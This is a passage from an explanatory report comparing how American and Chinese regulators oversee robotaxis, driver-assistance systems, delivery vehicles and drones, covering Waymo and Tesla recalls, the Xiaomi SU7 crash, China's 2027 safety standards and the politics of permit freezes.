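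The second recall that Waymo filed on 19 November followed a collision at a junction. A car had been following a police officer's hand signals until something hid the officer from view. Waymo finished updating its fleet to fix the problem on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall. Both 19 November recalls covered all 4,488 cars and appear in the same public database, although Waymo couldn't yet solve the problem behind the first.

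### What Washington plans to change

The SELF DRIVE Act, which Congress has considered, would be the first federal statute devoted to the safety of driverless cars, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It would require NHTSA to write a new kind of safety standard. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reported that the bill would also override state laws on driverless vehicles and let companies build them without steering wheels. An industry group that represents Waymo supports the bill, and unions oppose it.

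The bill passed a House subcommittee by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Debbie Dingell, a Democrat who had introduced the draft with Republican Bob Latta, withdrew her sponsorship and voted against the bill, though she still expected a bipartisan law eventually. Congress Docket, an unofficial tracker, records no later step. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a House that Democrats won in November.

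The main dispute is whether federal law should override state law. Companies want one set of national rules. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told the subcommittee that some of the proposals before it were "anti-consumer gifts to industry" that would weaken federal powers and eliminate state protections. The freeway ban supports this objection. If a new law had removed California's power to restrict Waymo's permit before NHTSA had an equally fast way to act, the cars could have stayed on the state's freeways until Waymo chose to stop.

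The House handles driverless lorries separately from cars because one committee oversees commercial vehicle operations and another oversees car safety (Holland & Knight, 2026). The transportation committee passed a large road-funding bill in May. *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) reported that critics think the bill would allow a rapid rollout of untested autonomous vehicles, but that the committee's likely next chair, the Democrat Rick Larsen, doesn't want to start again.

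Without waiting for Congress, NHTSA plans to define "behavioral competencies", the things a driverless vehicle must be able to do in traffic, and tests to measure them. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, said in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that a manufacturer should be able to know "with certainty" whether its vehicle passes. He hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The work is at an early stage, with the first request for comments, a step that comes before a proposed rule, scheduled for October 2026 in the federal agenda published by OMB, the White House budget office.

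The same agenda classifies the plan for a new driving test as deregulatory, presenting uniform tests as an alternative to the "patchwork" of state rules. Federal vehicle standards generally prevent states from setting different standards for the same aspect of a vehicle's performance. A federal driving test might therefore displace some of California's requirements even if the SELF DRIVE Act never passes.

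Meanwhile, NHTSA is removing rules written for human drivers. In June it proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in vehicles that no human will ever drive. According to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026), such vehicles would still have to stop within the same distance. NHTSA also wants to remove or amend the mirror requirement. These changes are sensible in themselves, since robotaxi passengers don't need a brake pedal. The timing is less reassuring, because companies may be exempted from the old hardware rules years before they have to pass a test of how the software drives.

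### From a test plate to paying passengers in China

China divides authority over driverless cars among three ministries and city governments. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates vehicles as products and must approve ordinary car models before they go on sale. The Ministry of Public Security runs the traffic police, who issue plates and deal with violations and crashes. The Ministry of Transport regulates taxi services, so it wrote the guidelines on remote safety officers. City governments decide which roads a company may use and whether it can move to the next stage.

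Under the three ministries' 2021 trial rules, a company begins by testing its car on a closed course, then submits a declaration that the car is safe enough for public roads. Once the local authorities confirm it, the police issue a temporary plate and the company can start road tests with a safety driver. Before a car can carry passengers or goods in a trial service, it must have driven itself for at least 240 hours or 1,000 km in the area where the service will run, without breaking traffic laws or causing a crash. Cities can require more, and Shenzhen and several others have also passed their own regulations.

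After that, the company applies for permission to charge fares, usually in a stage called "demonstration operations", and finally for full commercial service. For example, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026), the carmaker Xpeng announced in October 2026 that it had a licence to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, a stage regarded as the last major test before commercial approval. Cities handle the removal of the safety driver separately. Typically, the safety driver moves first to the passenger seat, then to a remote centre.

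A Chinese company therefore needs several approvals and must repeat much of the process in each new city. Volkswagen's joint venture in Anhui province, for example, received its permit to road-test a Level 3 car from Hefei, where it is based. Officials in each city where a service operates may also be able to stop it.

How strict the process is depends on the city that runs it. Cities want investment and a reputation for new technology, so they have a reason to be lenient. Zhuzhou let Hello begin trials only two months after the company entered the industry. The city may have followed every step correctly before the crash that December, but if so, the steps were too easy for a company with so little experience.

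### The safety standard for 2027

On 4 August 2026, MIIT announced a mandatory national standard for automated driving systems, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reported that it covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems in passenger and goods vehicles with at least four wheels (categories M and N). These include robotaxis, buses, lorries and private cars. The standard excludes automated parking.

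Manufacturers will have to test their systems in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads. Simulation lets a company repeat a scenario, such as a child stepping out from behind a van, ten thousand times while varying the child's speed and the lighting. A closed course shows whether the real sensors detect a dummy child and the real brakes stop the car. Public roads expose the car to situations that nobody anticipated. None of the three is enough alone, because simulated sensors are imperfect, closed courses are predictable and dangerous situations on public roads are rare.

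The standard also regulates the company. Cheng (2026), in *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles*, reported that manufacturers must manage safety during design, development, production and operation after deployment, and must have risk management systems. A company could comply by keeping complete risk registers that its managers ignore, though Reason would have expected the new practices to improve habits over time.

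In Level 3 cars, the system must monitor whether the driver is ready to take over. Companies must tell users about the system's limits and their responsibilities in manuals, on websites and on the car's screens. CNA's *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) also reports that vehicles must have a deactivation override.

A separate mandatory standard, in force since January 2026, requires an onboard recorder to log events such as the automated system switching on or off, prompting a human to take over, or detecting a collision. After a crash, investigators can use the log to find out whether the software or a person was driving. The public learns this only if officials release their findings.

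China's 2027 standard sets a binding national requirement for how companies develop driverless systems, while NHTSA is still deciding what to test. NHTSA wants objective tests with a clear pass mark, which leave less room for favouritism or argument, but companies may tune their software to pass them. China's management requirements are harder to game with a single software update, but an assessor has to judge whether a company's risk-management system is adequate. How strict the standard is will depend on those assessors and on how MIIT treats the thousands of robotaxis already in service.

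### Approval first or correction afterwards

The case for approving a service before it starts is that pedestrians haven't agreed to take part in an experiment, and that a regulator has the most influence over a company still waiting for permission. Requiring the company to show how its cars behave on a flooded road or near a school bus could expose some faults before anyone is in danger.

Test driving alone can't establish that a car is safe. At the rate in Waymo's benchmark, average American drivers would have about 0.19 injury crashes in the 50,000 test miles California requires, so they would have an 83% chance of having none. A system with three times as many injury crashes per mile would still have a 57% chance. China's national minimum of 1,000 km is far too short to measure crash rates and can only weed out cars that make obvious mistakes. Most of the value of approval has to come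 from demanding scenario tests and a critical reading of the safety case.

Approval can also go out of date as software changes. Waymo's first school-bus recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), covered software released from 20 August 2025 until the update of 5 November. That suggests a new version introduced the fault, or made it worse, long after California had approved the service. Requiring full approval for every update would delay updates that fix faults as well as those that introduce them. China's requirement to manage safety throughout a system's life is a better approach, provided somebody checks compliance after launch.

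The argument for correcting faults after deployment is that real traffic reveals more than any test, and that delay also does harm. Waymo has about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than its human benchmark. At the four million miles a week it reported in February 2026, that is about 12 fewer injury crashes a week, assuming its rides replace average human driving. Keeping Waymo off the road until it was perfect would have prevented the school-bus violations but probably led to more injuries.

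Nobody knew this before Waymo had driven many millions of miles, though, and Cruise looked like a plausible rival until 2023. Correcting problems after deployment works well only if the company reports honestly, the repair works and someone can stop the cars quickly when it doesn't. Cruise did not report honestly, and Waymo's freeway update did not fix the problem. California did stop the cars quickly, on 11 November, two days after they entered the closure near Burlingame. North Carolina requires no special permit and has no comparable power to stop them.

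A sensible system would combine the two: companies would start small, gain wider permission as evidence accumulates, and have to prove they had fixed a problem before resuming a suspended service. California's rules and the staged permits in Chinese cities come close to this on paper. The American system is weakest in states that require almost nothing of companies, where the only other safeguard is a federal agency that has not yet written a driving test for driverless cars.

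### Public orders and private instructions

American regulators mostly act through documents that outsiders can read. In its recall report, filed on 17 June, Waymo promised software improvements in general terms, and in a second version, from 2 July, it added what it had changed and when. Competitors can use both versions to check their own cars for the same fault, and journalists can compare the promised repair with what happened in October. The DMV has also given its reason for the freeway ban and the condition for lifting it, so Waymo knows what it has to prove and could challenge the decision.

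Written procedures can be slow, and they encourage companies to argue about definitions. They can also lead regulators to deal with defects one at a time, even when several have a common cause. NHTSA lists Waymo cars passing a school bus, entering a closed freeway lane and losing track of a police officer's hand signals as separate items. All three might come from the same weakness in how the software handles temporary instructions that override the usual rules of the road, but NHTSA can record three recalls without either side having to settle whether they do.

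Chinese officials can act more broadly than American regulators, and with less proof. They can summon companies or cities, tell them to inspect their operations and hold back new permits, as they reportedly did nationwide after the Wuhan outage. This is an advantage when the cause of a failure is unknown and might affect every fleet. An American regulator would struggle to find the legal power to slow every robotaxi company for three months on suspicion alone.

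But an unpublished instruction is hard to learn from or contest. Companies that weren't at the meeting don't know what worried the officials, and passengers can't tell whether the problem went away or the ministry lost interest. Officials can also use this informal power for other purposes, such as calming taxi drivers in 2024, and outsiders can't always tell why they acted.

Neither country uses only one method. In July 2026, Morrison wrote to American companies about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency crews, and summoned them to meetings. According to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026), NHTSA didn't name the companies or identify any incident. A Chinese ministry might handle it in much the same way, but without making the letter public. China has now put its main technical requirements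 into a published, legally binding standard. It could easily go further by publishing the reason whenever a city or ministry suspends a service, and what the operator must do to resume it.

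## Do driver assistance, delivery vehicles and drones show the same differences?

With robotaxis, American regulators publish more, while Chinese officials act faster and more broadly. That comparison depends on a few companies and serious incidents. Driver assistance provides a much bigger test. Gasgoo's *Mandatory NOA Standards Loom* (2026) reports that about 61 million passenger cars in China had Level 2 systems by August 2026. Roughly 15 million of them could follow a navigation route, changing lanes and taking slip roads while the driver watched. Evidence about delivery vehicles and drones is much more limited.

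### The Xiaomi crash

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h on an expressway near Tongling, in Anhui province. Xiaomi, an electronics company, had launched the SU7 as its first car a year earlier. The car's Level 2 system, Navigate on Autopilot (NOA), was steering. Roadworks had closed part of the road ahead, diverting traffic into a lane of the opposite carriageway. According to Xiaomi's account, reported in Shen's *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three*, the system detected an obstacle, sounded an alert and began to slow the car. The driver then took over, braked and steered, but the car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h and caught fire. Three university students died.

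Xiaomi's timeline, which Carscoops reported, put the alert at 10:44:24 pm, two to four seconds before the impact. At that speed, a car covers 129 metres in four seconds. On dry asphalt it needs about 76 metres to stop, plus 32 metres for every second the driver takes to react. With the full four seconds, a driver who braked hard within a second and a half could just have stopped in time, but not one who needed two seconds to look up and understand the scene. In the actual crash, the car still had about 70% of its kinetic energy when it hit the barrier.

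Xiaomi sent a team to Tongling the next day, gave the police its driving data on 31 March and had published its own account by 1 April. KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* described the published data as partial. Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, promised that the company would take responsibility, according to TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025). Xiaomi disclosed far more about the crash than Baidu did about the Wuhan outage, but it was under great pressure. TechNode reported that its market value had fallen by more than HK$125 billion ($16 billion), although American tariffs were pulling down share prices across the market that week.

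Xiaomi emphasized that a human was in control at the end. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) says the vehicle broke the traffic rules for roadworks. It mentions the crash only as background to a study of traffic law, so its description isn't an independent finding. But a system that warns of a closed lane four seconds before the car hits a barrier gives the driver very little chance of avoiding the crash, even if the driver takes control.

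People also asked whether the victims could have opened the doors. Xiaomi correctly replied in 2025 that every door had a mechanical release under a storage panel, which would work without electricity. But in August 2026, nine carmakers recalled about 4.2 million cars because such releases were hard to find. *Tesla, Eight Other Carmakers Issue China's Largest NEV Recall* (Huang, 2026) reports that they blended in with the surrounding trim. Tesla accounted for nearly 3 million of the cars. AutoTechInsight's *Tesla, eight carmakers recall 4.27 million EVs in mainland China* puts Xiaomi's share at 390,435 SU7s.

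Nobody has established that the doors affected the outcome of the Tongling crash. After a later crash in Chengdu, forensic examiners concluded that the driver of a speeding SU7 Ultra had died from the fire rather than the impact, according to City News Service's *Xiaomi SU7 Ultra Hit 203 km/h Before Fiery Fatal Crash* (2026).

### How Chinese officials responded

The official response lasted more than a year, but parts of it had begun before the crash.

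| Date | Event | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Work begins on a Level 2 safety standard | Standards committee |
| 25 February 2025 | New rules on crash reports and software updates | MIIT and the market regulator |
| 29 March 2025 | Fatal crash near Tongling | – |
| 16 April 2025 | Meeting with carmakers about testing and advertising | MIIT |
| August 2025 | Draft rules on recalls and on the naming of driver assistance | MIIT and the market regulator |
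| 17 September 2025 | Draft of the Level 2 standard | MIIT |
| 19 September 2025 | Recall of 116,887 SU7s | Xiaomi and the market regulator |
| 2 July 2026 | Announcement of the final standard | MIIT |

MIIT met nearly 60 industry representatives on 16 April, 18 days after the crash. It told them to stop using "smart driving" and "autonomous driving" in advertisements for driver assistance, according to a transcript described in Reuters' *China bans 'smart' and 'autonomous' driving terms from vehicle ads* (2025). Its public statement was milder and told companies to test their systems rigorously, explain the limits and avoid exaggeration, according to Xiao's *Chinese Regulator Forbids Carmakers From Overhyping Smart Driving Features* (2025).

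MIIT also restricted how carmakers change software after a sale. ETSC's *China bans public beta testing of automated driving systems* (2025), a news item from a European road safety group, cited media reports that companies would need approval before testing software on customers' cars or sending out updates. CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission, Recall*, a law firm's summary, describes less sweeping written rules from February, under which a minor update needed only a filing, while a change to a car's main technical parameters needed a permit.

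The police warned carmakers that misleading advertisements could bring fines of up to ten times the cost of the advertisement and up to two years in prison for executives, according to Bloomberg's *China Reining In Smart Driving Tech Weeks After Fatal Crash* (2025). In August, the market regulator and MIIT proposed putting the restrictions on names and promotion into a formal notice, China Daily reported.

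This resembles the response to the Wuhan outage. Officials acted within weeks and addressed the whole industry, but outsiders learned of the strictest instructions from a leaked transcript. For Level 2, however, MIIT later published detailed rules.

The Xiaomi recall took longer, coming almost six months after the crash (Caixin Global, *Xiaomi Recalls 117,000 SU7 EVs in China Over Driver Assistance Safety Risks*, 2025). The market regulator said the cars had defects in recognising, warning about and handling certain extreme situations with NOA switched on (Wu, *Xiaomi Auto to Recall Third of Delivered SU7 Amid ADAS Safety Risks*, 2025). The recall covered cars built up to 30 August 2025, so Xiaomi kept making cars with the fault for five months after the crash.

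Xiaomi described the same recall more positively. In a statement added to Notebookcheck's *Xiaomi recalls 117,000 SU7 electric sedans* (2025), the company said it had acted "under proactive recall protocols" and wanted to "ensure optimal system performance". Neither Xiaomi nor the regulator appears to have published a finding that the recalled fault caused the crash.

### What the Level 2 standard requires

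The new standard, GB 47955-2026, is China's first mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems. Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) reported that the standard covers single-lane, multi-lane and navigation-assisted systems and sets requirements for data recording, instructions and driver training. From 1 January 2027, new models must comply to get approval. Gasgoo reported that a system must lock itself for at least 30 minutes after repeated misuse.

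The drafting committee explained the tests in a note to the September 2025 version, *智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求 编制说明* (2025). The final standard may differ. In one test, a car must recognise a roadworks zone and avoid hitting anything by changing lanes or braking. Most track tests take place at the highest speed the driver can set, which could be 120 km/h on a motorway. The committee had reached version 0.8 of its draft two weeks before the Tongling crash. Its note lists typical accidents among the sources for the tests, but doesn't establish whether this crash prompted the roadworks test.

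The draft required only one run of each track test, so a system that failed one run in five would have an 80% chance of passing any given test. Other parts of the assessment would partly offset this weakness, because testers would also drive the car for 72 hours on each type of road where the system works, and manufacturers would have to submit safety documents.

If a driver looked away, the draft's driver-monitoring rules gave the system five seconds to issue a warning, three more to strengthen it, another five to tell the driver to take direct control, and a final ten to begin stopping the car. That adds up to 23 seconds, in which a car at 116 km/h covers about 740 metres.

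A crash in Jiangxi province shows the limits of such deadlines. Internet Info Agency's *Changan Qiyuan A07 Crash Kills Three* (2026) summarised the official investigation. At about 4 a.m. on 2 October 2025, a driver switched on the assistance system and took both hands off the wheel 26 seconds later. Within about another 14 seconds, the car hit an illegally parked lorry. Under the draft rules, the system would have warned the driver before the impact, but it wouldn't have had to begin an emergency stop for at least another nine seconds. Preventing such a crash therefore depends mainly on whether the car detects the lorry. The draft also included tests of this and required automatic emergency braking.

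Xiaomi, Tesla, BYD and many other companies helped to write the standard, according to Internet Info Agency's *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released* (2026). They know the technology best, but they would also have to comply with the standard. Public consultation on the April 2026 version lasted one week. According to Gasgoo, MIIT said the final standard is stricter than the equivalent United Nations regulation on several points, including driver monitoring.

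### Who can read the crash reports?

China's February 2025 rules require carmakers to report more to regulators than NHTSA's rules do, as CMS explains. A carmaker must report a collision involving a Level 2 system within 48 hours, or within 24 if the collision injures or kills someone. Every quarter, it must also report how far its cars drove with the system on and how often the system shut down because of a failure.

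| Level 2 reporting | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for a fatal crash | 24 hours | Five days |
| Distance driven with the system on | Reported every quarter | Not collected under the federal order |
| Readers | MIIT and the market regulator | The public, apart from redactions |
| Penalty for failing to report | None specific to the rules; general fines of up to 1 million yuan ($141,000) | Up to $27,874 a day |

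If companies comply, Chinese regulators can calculate how often each company's cars crash per kilometre with driver assistance on. The American public can read about individual crashes, but neither country's public can calculate a crash rate.

Chinese authorities do publish some crash investigations in great detail. The Jiangxi report timed the driver's actions to the second. In Dongguan, Guangdong province, a ride-hailing car hit a slow cement lorry in January 2026, killing a passenger. Six months later, 东莞市政府事故调查组's *东莞滨海湾广深沿江高速公路“1·22”一般道路交通事故调查报告* (2026) gave both vehicles' speeds, the lorry's excess weight and the car's brake test results. The investigators also recommended penalties and reviewed the work of three government agencies, but they didn't discuss driver assistance.

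Both of those crashes involved lorries, and the Dongguan team worked under China's workplace safety law. The Tongling car was a private vehicle, which may be why no similar report on it seems to be public. That explanation is weaker for the Zhuzhou robotaxi crash, since Hello was running a commercial trial.

The investigators in Jiangxi held the two drivers directly responsible. Reason, the psychologist who wrote about the three aircraft technicians, would also have asked why the system let a driver take both hands off the wheel at 4 a.m. Chinese rule-makers have begun to address that question in the new standard, which keeps the driver responsible but also requires the car to discourage misuse. In September 2025, a Chinese road safety association published *智能网联汽车道路交通事故调查处理指南*, a guideline for investigating crashes involving connected vehicles.

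Some Chinese crashes may never become public. Sidley mentioned allegations that the authorities had censored reports of deadly crashes, though it noted that some had still attracted wide attention. The Tongling crash was one of the most widely discussed in the country, so Xiaomi's relative openness afterwards may not be typical.

### Tesla in the United States

Tesla is the closest American comparison, with two Level 2 systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD). NHTSA opened an investigation into Autopilot in August 2021 after Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023, 28 months later, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger driver warnings through a software update.

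When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. It immediately opened another investigation into whether the recall had worked, because cars with the update had also crashed. The same question later arose about Waymo's school-bus and freeway updates.

NHTSA has also investigated FSD. Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars in February 2023 because the software could break traffic rules, for example by rolling through stop signs. Several crashes, one of them fatal, led to later investigations into whether the system was defective (Fortune, 2025). In October 2025, NHTSA opened another, covering about 2.9 million cars, after reports that FSD had driven through red lights and into the wrong lane.

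These actions were slow, but they left a long public record. The Xiaomi recall came much sooner after the crash that drew attention to NOA, and before any public explanation of that crash. The two timescales aren't strictly comparable, since NHTSA was looking for a pattern across many crashes and NOA was a newer product.

Lawsuits can also bring out evidence. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida in 2019 and ordered it to pay about $243 million. The jury put most of the blame on the driver, who had been reaching for a dropped phone. The victims' lawyers used crash data that an expert had recovered from the car's computer after Tesla said it couldn't find the data. Xiaomi, by contrast, gave its data to the police within two days. But giving data to the police doesn't make it public, and bereaved families may have different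 questions from the authorities.

In May 2026, BYD took the unusual step of promising to cover accidents for a year when owners used its city navigation system properly. Gasgoo quoted BYD's chairman, Wang Chuanfu, as saying that the company was taking on later-stage responsibilities "while still at the L2 stage". The guarantee gives BYD a good reason to prevent crashes, but it could also encourage drivers to trust the system too much. After BYD made a similar promise about automated parking in 2025, the share of owners using the feature rose from 21% to 93%. Accidents reportedly remained close to zero, but cars park at walking pace, so the result may not apply to city driving.

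California took more than three years to resolve a complaint about Tesla's marketing. In 2022, the DMV accused the company of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". In December 2025, it adopted a judge's finding that the marketing was deceptive, but gave Tesla time to change it before any suspension of sales. MIIT had dealt with the equivalent problem across China's whole car industry in one meeting. However, California gave Tesla a hearing at which to defend itself, which the Chinese carmakers apparently didn't get.

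Tesla's secrecy extends beyond its American crash reports to a safety review in Europe. Popa reported that the Dutch vehicle regulator approved FSD for supervised use in April 2026 and then sealed its own safety review at Tesla's request.

With driver assistance, the two governments differ in the same way as they do with robotaxis. The evidence for this is fairly strong because it comes from dated decisions in both countries. Among companies, the pattern partly reverses, since Xiaomi volunteered more about its worst crash than Tesla usually does. The evidence for this reversal is weaker because it relies heavily on one notorious crash and a company whose share price was falling sharply.

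### Delivery vans and pavement robots

China had more than 6,000 driverless delivery vehicles in over 100 city zones by the end of 2024, according to ChinaTalk. Specialist makers such as Neolix and Zelos supply small vans that carry parcels on ordinary roads, and Meituan and JD Logistics run their own vehicles. American driverless delivery mostly happens on pavements. ChinaTalk estimated that the United States had 3,000 to 5,000 pavement robots, including more than 2,000 from Serve Robotics, while road vehicles from companies like Nuro were still in pilots.

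The two fleets have similar numbers of vehicles but pose very different risks. As a rough example, a one-tonne van at 40 km/h has 500 times the kinetic energy of a 50 kg robot at 8 km/h. The van can kill a cyclist, while the robot is more likely to trip someone or block a wheelchair, and its operator can usually make it safe by stopping it.

The permits differ accordingly. Beijing's driving test zone gave Neolix, JD and Meituan some of the first Chinese permits for delivery vans in 2021 and told them to follow the traffic rules for non-motor vehicles. Other Chinese cities have made their own arrangements. In the United States, states and cities regulate pavement robots, and Virginia passed the first state law allowing them in 2017. Delivery vehicles that use the road must also meet federal standards, so Nuro needed an exemption from NHTSA in 2020 for one without mirrors or a windscreen.

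Crash reporting has gaps in both countries. The Standing General Order covers motor vehicles built mainly for public roads, so it may require a federal report for a crash involving a Nuro vehicle but generally not for one involving a pavement robot. In China, the rules for a van may depend on whether the city treats it as a motor vehicle. A small van without a cab might also fall outside China's 2027 standard for automated driving.

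There is not enough evidence to judge whether the robotaxi pattern extends to delivery vehicles. A fair test would need injuries per kilometre for comparable machines or, failing that, accounts of two similar accidents and what each operator did next. The fleet counts show that Chinese cities allowed heavier machines onto roads sooner. That could reflect confidence, lower labour costs for the operators' rivals, or pressure to attract industry, and it reveals little about how carefully the operators work.

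### Pilotless aircraft

Aviation regulators in both countries require approval before an aircraft carries passengers. In October 2023, China's aviation authority, the CAAC, gave EHang's EH216-S a type certificate, the first for a pilotless passenger aircraft of its kind. The electric two-seater has no cockpit controls, and staff supervise its flights from the ground. Existing rules were written for aircraft with a pilot on board, so the CAAC wrote special conditions for the EH216-S before certifying it.

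A type certificate approves only the aircraft's design. In April 2024, EHang received a production certificate, which allowed it to manufacture the aircraft under an approved quality system. In March 2025, the CAAC certified two operators to carry paying passengers, initially on short sightseeing flights. This process resembles the staged approval of Chinese robotaxis, but a national aviation regulator, rather than a city government eager for investment, controlled the main steps.

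The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also writes special criteria for new kinds of aircraft. It did so for piloted air taxis from Joby and Archer. In October 2024, it issued rules for training pilots and operating such aircraft. Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary, was developing a pilotless air taxi but was still years from carrying passengers when EHang received its type certificate.

The contrast between American self-certification and Chinese prior approval therefore does not extend to aircraft. China still removed the pilot first, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its regulators are generally more cautious. The evidence on certification is good because the approvals are on record, but it mostly concerns one small Chinese aircraft on limited routes. Differences between the aircraft may explain much of the gap in timing.

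The United States has a fairly open system for investigating delivery drone accidents. Operators under the FAA's main rule for small drones must report an accident within ten days if it seriously injures someone or does more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. Some delivery companies operate under separate airline-style certificates with their own conditions. The NTSB can also investigate drone accidents.

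In December 2024, two Amazon drones fell from the air within minutes of each other at a test site in Oregon. NTSB documents later showed that sensors had given false altitude readings in light rain. The software registered the drones as landed and switched off their motors. Amazon paused its delivery flights for about two months while it changed the software.

China also has a large delivery-drone business, with Meituan carrying meals in Shenzhen, and its national rules for unmanned aircraft came into force in January 2024. But an American case alone can't show whether Chinese investigators are less open about drones than American ones. That would require comparing it with whatever the CAAC, the operator and the city published about a similarly serious accident in China.

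## Are the differences cultural, or do law and incentives explain them?

Baidu has never publicly explained why its cars stopped in Wuhan. Its managers may see little value in openness, or they may face pressures that would silence an American company too. A good way to separate culture from rules is to compare how one company behaves in both countries. If Pony.ai discloses more about a crash in California than about one in Guangzhou, the rules probably matter more than its engineers' beliefs.

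### The rival explanations

At least six explanations compete with culture, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | How it would work | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Companies publish what the law makes public | A company's disclosure changes when it crosses a border |
| Lawsuits | Victims' lawyers force out internal records | Evidence emerges years later, against the company's wishes |
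| Press freedom and censorship | Journalists keep asking, or officials stop them | Companies explain only the failures that people already know about |
| Investor pressure | Shareholders react to bad or unexplained news | Companies explain failures that hurt the share price |
| Industrial policy | Officials protect companies they want to succeed | Large national companies get lenient treatment |
| Fear of unrest | Officials act to calm the public | Halts follow protests and traffic jams more than injuries |

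Lawsuits bring out evidence in the United States. In the Florida Autopilot case, the victims' lawyers used crash data that Tesla had said it couldn't find. But the threat of a lawsuit also gives a company a reason to publish less, which may be part of why Tesla redacts its reports. Lawsuits can't explain why Waymo publishes more than the law requires.

Frederic Bruneteau, a car industry consultant, told Fortune that Chinese companies might have a harder time after a crash in the United States than at home, where there is no free press and officials may be more tolerant of potential national champions. The Wuhan outage only partly supports his forecast. Censorship didn't keep the outage secret, since Chinese journalists covered it for months and openly criticised Baidu, but they couldn't get an answer. In San Francisco, a state regulator with power over Waymo's permit and officials at a city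 hearing were asking the same questions as reporters.

Investors seem to have had little effect on disclosure. When Bloomberg reported the 2026 permit freeze, Baidu's shares fell by as much as 3.9% and those of Pony.ai and WeRide by about 2%, according to The Star. Shareholders in the two smaller companies lost money because of a fault in another company's cars, so they had good reason to want to know what the fault was. But investors also reward growth. The Wire China reported that Pony.ai and WeRide each lost about 1.1 billion yuan ($150 million) in the first nine months of 2025, and a company that needs to raise more money has a reason to play down bad news.

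Industrial policy doesn't fully explain the differences either. China named autonomous driving as a key technology in its Made in China 2025 plan, and Fortune (2024) contrasted the strategic priority Beijing gave it with Washington's voluntary guidelines. But if Chinese officials had put protecting national champions first, they would hardly have held up permits for the whole industry in 2026. They may still have protected Baidu by not publishing what they found.

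Descriptions of which country is more cautious also reversed within about two years. In 2024, a Reuters story in the Inquirer described China as aggressive in approving trials and the United States as quick to investigate and suspend after accidents. By May 2026, Gioino was drawing the opposite contrast. China had frozen permits, while American regulators had left Waymo on the road after one of its cars drove past police at an Atlanta crime scene and another blocked ambulances during a shooting in Austin. Then in November, California banned Waymo from its freeways. National culture doesn't change that quickly, so these descriptions mostly reflect whichever accident had happened last.

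### A freeze that was about jobs

China's readiness to stop issuing permits may not reflect caution, since its previous freeze had little to do with safety. In June 2024, Apollo Go opened its driverless service to nearly all of Wuhan. It had about 400 cars and 1% of the market, according to the summary of Zhai (2025) in *Can Driverless Taxis Ensure Safety and Punctuality?* About 29,400 ride-hailing cars worked in the city on an average day. But Apollo Go's fares undercut human drivers. The Wire China quoted a public letter in which a Wuhan taxi company complained that the technology was starving people at the bottom of society. Residents protested, and the city government reduced its support, which slowed Apollo Go's expansion.

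The effects spread to Beijing and Guangzhou, which also slowed their plans for driverless cars, according to the summary of *Policy Cooling Period Ends as Robotaxis Set for Public Testing* (Zhai, 2025). The industry called this a "policy cooling-off period" and thought it was ending after nearly six months, when Wuhan and Beijing completed new regulations in the last two days of December. Bloomberg's account in The Star dates the freeze on approvals from late 2024 to early 2025, so a general slowdown probably came before the formal freeze.

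Officials may have been thinking partly of a crash in Wuhan that year, in which an Apollo Go car hit a jaywalker and caused minor injuries, though that would be an odd reason for Guangzhou to delay a law. Bloomberg's explanation was that regulators wanted to calm public sentiment.

| Event | People hurt | Known official response |
|---|---|---|
| Protests in Wuhan, 2024 | None reported | Approvals frozen for several months; policy slowed in other cities |
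| Apollo Go car drives into a construction pit in Chongqing, August 2025 | None | No wider action reported |
| Hello crash in Zhuzhou, December 2025 | Two, both in intensive care | One company's service in one city |
| Apollo Go outage in Wuhan, March 2026 | None, according to police | Baidu's Wuhan service suspended; new permits reportedly frozen nationwide |

The two broadest responses followed the events that upset or inconvenienced the most people, while the crash with the worst injuries led to a local response. This is the pattern we would expect if officials feared unrest. But a regulator concerned only with safety might have responded the same way in 2026, because a fault that stops 100 cars at once could exist in every fleet, whereas the Zhuzhou crash might have come from one inexperienced company's mistakes. Four events are too few to determine which explanation is right. However,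 the 2024 freeze shows that Chinese officials will halt approvals even when nothing is wrong with the cars, so a halt alone is weak evidence that they put safety first.

Concern about jobs also shapes the permits. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai 'model' sets pace for robotaxi services* (2025) explains that robotaxi companies there must partner with traditional taxi companies. The stated purpose is to use the taxi companies' knowledge and experience, but the rule also gives those companies a share in a business that threatens them.

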